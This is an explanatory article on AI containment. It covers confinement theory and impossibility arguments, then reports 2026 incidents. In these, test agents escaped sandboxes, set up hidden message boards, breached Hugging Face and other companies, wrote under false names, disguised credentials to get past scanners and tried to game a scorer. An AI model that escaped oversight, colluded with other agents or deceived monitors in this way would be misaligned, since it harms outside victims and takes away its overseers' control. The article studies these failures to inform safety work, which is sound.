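# Are AI containment failures documented or assumed? Failed safeguards and the claim that containment cannot work in principle

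## What is being claimed when someone says that AI cannot be contained?

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an artificial intelligence system can reach or affect, whatever the system is trying to do. For example, a developer might run a model on a computer with no internet connection, or a company might let a model read its files but give it no means of changing them. Computer scientists studied the same problem for ordinary programs in the early 1970s. In the 2010s, philosophers asked whether people could keep a machine far more intelligent than themselves in a "box" and still get some use out of it. Containment became news in 2026, after AI agents (models set up to take actions with tools over many steps) got out of environments in which their developers were testing them.

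People who discuss this history sometimes conclude that AI "cannot be contained". The phrase can mean that a particular barrier failed, that barriers will become less effective as models improve, or that no barrier could ever be guaranteed to work. A server log can show whether a barrier failed on a given day but not whether a guarantee is possible, so a documented failure does not by itself establish that containment is impossible in principle.

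### Containment and the other safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm by or through an AI system, and containment is one kind. The most familiar form of containment is the sandbox, a computing environment, cut off from other systems, where developers test or run a model. Limits on the accounts, passwords and tools a model can use also count as containment.

Trained refusals come from the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, and the protection is as reliable as the behavior that training produced. Misuse filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Monitoring means that people or other programs watch what a model does. It doesn't block anything on its own, so it helps only if somebody can intervene in time.

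These safeguards fail separately. When a user talks a chatbot into giving instructions that its developers trained it to withhold, a refusal has failed, but nothing has left a sandbox and the chatbot has no more access to the outside world than before. A model that refuses reliably can still be running in a sandbox that someone forgot to disconnect from the internet. Calling both "containment failures" hides the difference between a model that gave a bad answer and a model that had access to things its developers meant to keep from it.

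It also matters when the failure happened. Developers run evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do, and they often switch off some safeguards first, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would hide the ability they want to measure. During training, a model may practise tasks in a sandbox while developers are still adjusting it. Deployment is use for real work, including work inside the company that built the model, which may begin well before the public release. Writers often say that a safeguard "failed in deployment" when it failed in a test. This mistake is easy to make because a failure during a test can do real damage. For example, OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a failure of that kind is evidence about the barriers around the test, and customers may use the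 same model behind quite different barriers.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

In the computing version of the problem, a customer runs somebody else's program on his own private data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named the task of preventing this. He required the measures to hold for any program, including one written to leak, but accepted that they might stop some programs from doing their jobs. Being confined, he wrote, is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs, which still distinguishes containment from trained refusals.

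Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file that the owner can read later. A less obvious one is the bill sent to the owner, because the amount can carry a message. The program can also vary the load it puts on the machine, and another program can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson used the term covert channels for routes like system load that nobody designed for passing information.

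Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop all of this. Lampson thought such total isolation "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer confine every program the first one calls, unless the customer trusts it, and that the designers of the trusted core of the operating system list every possible channel and close each one. For covert channels, the customer specifies in advance what an observer will see, and the system enforces it, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can instead accept a limit on how much information leaks.

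Lampson believed that such a system was possible in principle. The channels were surprisingly many, "but certainly not infinite". He conceded, however, that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way of finding them all in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer might never know whether the list was complete. Much of the later argument about AI concerns how seriously to take that concession.

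In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) applied the idea to a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds. They examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. This raises a difficulty that Lampson's customer did not have, because the oracle's keepers cannot block its answers without defeating its purpose, and whoever reads an answer may act on it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

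Nick Bostrom, one of the three, then gave the subject its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the ways of controlling an AI into motivation selection, which shapes what the system wants, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, list his forms of capability control:

- boxing, which limits the system's physical and informational contact with the world
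- incentives, which make it depend on rewards that people control
- stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or data
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous

Capability control is a wider category than containment. It includes boxing, which is containment in the strict sense, but also stunting, which makes the system weaker, and tripwires, which monitor the system and can shut it down.

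Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human interests. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group on his book, gives as a reason that boxes and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without offering a way to use it fully, and that somebody less careful may meanwhile build one with no constraints. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a well-meaning one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. This reason for treating containment as a stopgap does not require containment to be impossible, because even a perfect box would not stop someone else from building an unconstrained system.

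Some readers thought the book relied on the stronger idea anyway. The same post quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who complained that the impossibility of containing such an AI was "pretty much assumed". He wanted more thought given to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

### Three claims

The documented-failure claim is that a named safeguard failed at a named time. This is an existential claim, so one good record proves it. The opposite claim, that no safeguard has failed, is much harder to establish. A lack of records does little to support it because, as Lampson noted, a leak generally leaves no sign that anything happened, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong answers he can use as evidence.

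The impossibility claim is that no method can guarantee the containment of a sufficiently general or capable system, so a single working method would refute it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a warning about such claims from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky points out that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He was discussing the claim that nobody could build an AI with benign goals, but the same reasoning applies to containment.

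The claim that AI cannot be contained is about guarantees, so a counterexample would need a sound demonstration that a containment method works for every system of the relevant kind. A sandbox that has held for ten years is not enough, because the next model might get out. The demonstration would also have to meet the right definition of success, and the literature uses more than one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Total isolation fails that test because it also blocks harmless actions, but it counts as confinement by Lampson's standard, however useless the result. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and disagree about whether anyone can contain it. The well-known argument that containment is impossible in principle, which rests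 on the halting problem (the question whether a given program will ever stop), uses the more demanding definition.

The pace claim is that containment will fall behind capability whatever feasible effort people put into it. Because it compares two rates, a single observation cannot establish it. One would need to measure, at several dates, what models can get past and what developers can build to hold them, preferably on a common scale. The starting positions also matter, because if containment begins well ahead, capability can grow faster for years before it catches up. The claim also covers every feasible level of effort, so a trend recorded while developers spent little on containment doesn't show that containment would fall behind if they spent more.

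In the passage, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem of building a benign AI was solvable "but no one will get around to solving it in time". This pessimistic forecast is easy to confuse with the pace claim, but it leaves open the possibility that people would succeed if they tried harder, which the pace claim denies.

Neither the pace claim nor the impossibility claim implies the other. If a sound containment method took ten years to apply to each new model, containment would be possible in principle but would always come too late. Or there might be no method that guarantees containment, even though the methods in use improve fast enough to contain every model anyone builds.

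### A lock as an example

A misconfiguration in an AI system is a safeguard that was missing or wrongly set up. It is like a shop's back door that nobody locked on the night of a theft, so the lock was never tested. The shopkeeper can confirm this by asking who closed up, and the remedy is a better closing routine.

If the door was locked and a thief picked it, the evidence is different (scratches inside the keyway, perhaps a camera recording) and so is the lesson, which is that this thief can open this lock. Both cases support a documented-failure claim, because the door failed to keep someone out. But the shopkeeper learns something about the strength of locks only if the lock was picked, and even then she learns nothing about the better model in the locksmith's window.

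Now suppose a mathematician offers a proof that no lock resists every picker. Checking it means examining the definitions, such as what counts as a lock and which tools the pickers may use, and then the steps. Visiting the shop would not help. If the proof is sound, then for each lock there is some possible picker who can open it. It does not follow that one picker can open every lock, or that anyone now living can open the shopkeeper's. Nor would picking a thousand locks prove the mathematician's claim, since the next lock might hold.

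An insurer might instead claim that thieves are improving faster than locksmiths. To support that, it would need years of data on how long the best pickers take to open the best new locks at a given price, and some reason to think that locksmiths could not catch up if shopkeepers paid more.

### Two senses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, noticed that he and others used it to mean either a mathematical proof of impossibility, conditional on specified axioms, or "I can't see any way to do that." His example of the first was gears, which people understand well enough to prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics will make a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that all his own uses of the word had been of the second kind.

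He thought that "I can't see any way" was poor evidence about the world, because it mostly reflects how well the speaker understands the subject. He had once dismissed a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible, and had ignored the problem of making an AI friendly for the same reason. After he had worked on both problems for some time, they seemed very hard rather than impossible. This is one man's account of how his views changed, and a problem can come to seem less impossible without being solved. Still, it is a fair reason to ask anyone who calls containment impossible which sense they mean.

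A proof also has limits because it depends on its axioms, a condition Yudkowsky includes in his wording. The result about gears covers only gears that obey known physics. Similarly, a person can accept every line of a proof about containment and still doubt that its axioms describe a model running in a data centre.

Yampolskiy says he is trying to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense, and he concludes that the control problem has no solution and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI". His conclusion is broader than "AI cannot be contained" because he counts shaping a system's goals as control, as well as limiting what it can do. But it covers fewer systems, since he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. His argument also depends on the premise that partial safety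 is not enough where human survival is at stake, because without it the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a very small risk.

Yampolskiy bases part of his case on the burden of proof. He writes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. That may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the problem cannot be solved. By itself, it amounts to saying that nobody in the field can see a way to solve it. Shortly after announcing his negative conclusion, Yampolskiy himself remarks that nobody can yet say with any confidence whether the problem is solvable.

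## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

One good record is enough to document a containment failure, and this break-in has several, from parties with different interests. Hugging Face published a disclosure in July 2026 and then a technical timeline. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents had done. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they found in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI had let them read. The accounts agree on the main events, but almost the only evidence of what happened inside OpenAI before 7 July is OpenAI's own account.

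### The test environment

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

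Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet. It did not keep its users' activity separate, and many research runs logged in with the same credential. The isolation of all these sandboxes therefore depended on one program connected to both the agents and the internet.

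### Warnings from May to early July

In OpenAI's account, the trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own, using the service as a message board. The credential OpenAI had given the agents let them write files, so they did not have to break anything. A shared file is one of the obvious leaks on Lampson's list.

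By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

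Other agents had already used Hugging Face users' credentials six weeks before the July attack. On 26 May, these agents, which had permission to use the internet through a controlled cache, found six users' credentials publicly exposed and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They still advised that the run did not need to stop.

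Agents used their administrator access for another week, until the volume of their activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths they knew of and switched to a rebuilt copy of Artifactory. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board.

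On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service began running, an agent reached a public website. The repairs had closed particular routes through Artifactory, but the service still sat between the agents and the internet.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

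Agents set up new message boards on 8 July, this time by putting messages in the names of folders, which required no more access than installing a package. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. It posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

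On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents used a malicious dataset to obtain more credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. According to OpenAI, they then took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

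OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this timeline at length. The timeline begins two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' use of other parties' systems on the way to Hugging Face.

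Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. The company thought it could be either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It had no reason to suspect a developer's safety test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, misuse filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model instead.

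On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents were still active. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around Artifactory. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

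On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Nobody disputes whose agents they were because the two companies' independently kept logs matched.

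The alert of 19 July came more than eleven days after the first outside connection. It concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own network, so nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its monitoring detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it announced its involvement on 21 July. It later said that agents had been getting out of its research environment through the same service since 26 May.

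### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main board. To check how complete this material was, they sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

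Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In smaller samples, the investigators found that agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and some asked whether this was ethical. These doubts rarely stopped them, though one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part.

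The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have submitted the flag and passed, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

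In July OpenAI said the agents were looking for test solutions, and its technical report still mainly emphasizes looking up answers. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators said that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The motive matters because if agents only wanted answers, a developer could remove the temptation by keeping answers off the internet, whereas agents looking for anything that might help them fool a scorer have a reason to break into many more places.

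The investigation covered only seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to. These did not include how effective the safeguards were, how far the security compromise went, or how well OpenAI investigated and responded. The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May, or of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when they made judgment calls in drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

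Another weakness is that the three investigators could not read all the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and were in many cases millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents lied but were not confident they would have noticed. The transcripts are not entirely reliable either, since at least 96 contain commands or results that the agents under investigation had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test of the technique. The count of messages on the board is therefore more reliable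 than the account of the agents' motives, which depends on one model's interpretation of another's cryptic notes.

### Which causes were avoidable?

The slow escalation was the easiest failure for OpenAI to avoid, because its staff already had the information. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Responders saw the board again on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken over the service. Security teams routinely send reports like these to someone with the authority to stop the activity. But OpenAI's evaluations restarted two days after the third discovery, while the people in charge still did not know about the first. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

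The shared credential was also avoidable. Giving each user or program its own account, with only the access it needs, is one of the oldest rules in computer security. Agents used the shared credential to write to the first message board and as their starting point for taking over Artifactory in June. But OpenAI had removed it from new runs by 7 July, and agents built another board without it the next day, so the credential alone does not explain the July attack.

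The flaws in Artifactory are a harder case, because nobody can repair a flaw that nobody knows about. These flaws seem to have been unknown before the agents found them: Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. But people at OpenAI had known for six weeks that agents were getting out through Artifactory. Standard practice is to assume that any one component may fail and to put an independent barrier behind it, such as a firewall that lets the package service contact only a short list of approved addresses. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then went through Artifactory. On 20 July OpenAI at first cut off all outbound access from the research sandboxes, and it later removed Artifactory from them. Stricter isolation was therefore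 feasible, although OpenAI says its new controls slow down research.

The weak monitoring was also at least partly avoidable. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs. It had a good reason to switch off the filters for ExploitGym, but that reason does not apply to a monitor, which alerts staff without hiding what a model can do. With the filters off, preventing harm depended more on the sandbox, so OpenAI had reason to make it stricter than usual for this test.

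Known practices address the models' persistence less well than the other causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI could have dropped the most doubtful tasks, limited the time agents spent on them, or let agents report that a task could not be done. Each option has a drawback, because a task that no model has solved may only be very difficult, and measuring the limits of a model's ability requires difficult tasks.

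The training problem behind this is even harder. OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs that led to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It says that preventing such cheating takes constant effort and that some cases still slip through. It also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may be rare, but it was no longer unexpected in July, because on 12 May an agent without the file it needed had kept looking for a way to finish its task and had started the first message board.

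### Would production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". This can't be checked against logs, because those guardrails were not running during the incident. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the claim being believed, since it sells access to one of the models involved. It offers three kinds of evidence of varying strength.

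OpenAI says its tests found that the filters that block dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, but ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the filters would also flag an agent that was following its instructions, and would have prevented the break-in by stopping the test itself. The result doesn't show that the filters can tell an agent that stays within its task from one that has left it.

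After the incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This is evidence about preventing attacks rather than detecting them, and OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack, and 1% of that is seven, but it took only one agent to find the exposed credentials and post them for everyone. However, agents drew one another in, so a much smaller group might have made no progress.

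The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's test of "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is evidence about detection, and blocking an early step might have been enough to stop everything after it. But the agents in those records did not know about any reviewer. They spent days looking for ways to deceive a nonexistent scorer they had inferred from a paper, and they might have put similar effort into deceiving a real reviewer. OpenAI does not report how often auto-review flags harmless actions, which affects whether customers keep it switched on.

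There is little outside support for the claim. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the question, and Wijk and colleagues offer only an informed but untested opinion, in a footnote, that the cyber filters seem likely to have blocked many of the agents' actions. So it is plausible that a customer using GPT-5.6 Sol with every guardrail on would not have set off an attack like this one. The claim is less reassuring about OpenAI's own research, where training and evaluation runs often lack the production guardrails. The first message board and the first escapes to the internet both came from training runs.

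OpenAI similarly claims that the current version of the monitors that read its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a good result on the same events is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle new behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted staff, and they let the run continue.

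## In the other test and training incidents, was a barrier broken or was it missing?

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the one program that stood between their sandboxes and the internet. In several other incidents in 2026, the victims also found that an AI agent had been in their systems without permission, but the developer often had no working barrier to break. Because only a defeated barrier is evidence of how strong such barriers are, this section distinguishes three cases. A barrier was defeated if it was in place and an agent got past it, absent if the people running the test wrongly believed they had one, and never intended if they had decided to do without it.

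### Internet access left on by mistake

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organizations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers.

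The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, with the same kind of goal as ExploitGym's tasks but set in fictional scenarios. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online without either company knowing. The barrier was missing, so Claude had nothing to get past, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

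In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, a made-up company whose name matched a real web address. It instead broke into the real company at that address, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

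The missing barrier explains how Claude reached these companies but not why it kept going. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models respond better, but warns that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

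Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). That is a fair description of the barrier but a less convincing one of Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that when a model recognized a real system and carried on, it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but the company's detailed account mentions that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

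The same environment exposed OpenAI's models to the internet. OpenAI (2026), in a post on third-party evaluations, says that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. OpenAI's models had also been told that they were offline, and a fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model broke into the website and used credentials it found to operate the site. This may have been the same challenge that Opus 4.7 took, although neither company names the site. OpenAI adds that Irregular has reported related incidents at other, unnamed labs. A single wrong setting led to incidents at more than one developer, so these cases are not independent evidence about how often barriers fail.

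Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement in which Irregular argued that the findings of these evaluations show the need for rigorous testing. The models' behavior does show that need, but the test's configuration let that behavior affect real companies.

Much less is public about a case involving Google's Gemini. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in passing that the model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April. Its account does not describe any barrier, so it does not show whether Gemini broke one.

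### Internet access left on by choice

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, a kind of misuse filter. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

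Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent seems to have mistaken the project for one connected to its task. The agent invented people to vouch for its code and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. One suspicious outsider ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

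AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. The agents ran on virtual machines (simulated computers) that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, so that barrier went untested. AISI had intended no barrier between the agents and the public internet. Willison was surprised by this, but with the classifiers also off, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

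According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Such instructions work only if the model follows them, so they are not containment. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task.

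The open internet also let agents affect one another's tests. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents reused what it left, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used an access token left by another lab's agent.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when an alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself. Staff ended every run within an hour.

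### Was the Medicare agent in testing, training or use?

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, runs the website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On the Medicare site, it read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

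The accounts use different words for what the agent was doing. BusinessToday's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident happened during training exercises designed to evaluate OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI called it an internal evaluation. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* uses both terms. Information Age describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models and that OpenAI found by reviewing its evaluation and training runs. It was therefore not a customer's agent, and no account mentions an employee who needed the figures for real work. The agent was most likely being tested, since OpenAI knows what the run was for and the Australian references to training seem to describe the same exercise loosely. The published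 accounts do not show whether OpenAI also used the results for training.

The barrier the agent got past belonged to the Australian government. According to bzh.life, which cites Reuters, Albanese said that the agent kept looking for another way into the site after being repeatedly blocked. OpenAI had asked the agent to search the internet, so it was not meant to be offline. The incident is therefore evidence about the website's security and about how the model behaves when a site blocks it, but not about the strength of a sandbox.

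OpenAI was slow both to find the break-in and to report it. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the break-in, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon.

### Barriers that models got past

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case of a broken barrier. A model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some OpenAI staff could already use, took part in the NanoGPT speedrun during an internal evaluation. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub. The sandbox was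 designed to block outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

The entry did no obvious damage. OpenAI closed it quickly but could not take the information back, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it. In a separate task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked a credential the model was using, the model disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

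OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, rather than one action at a time, and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since. OpenAI published that statement, which covered only this model's internal use, on 20 July, a day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

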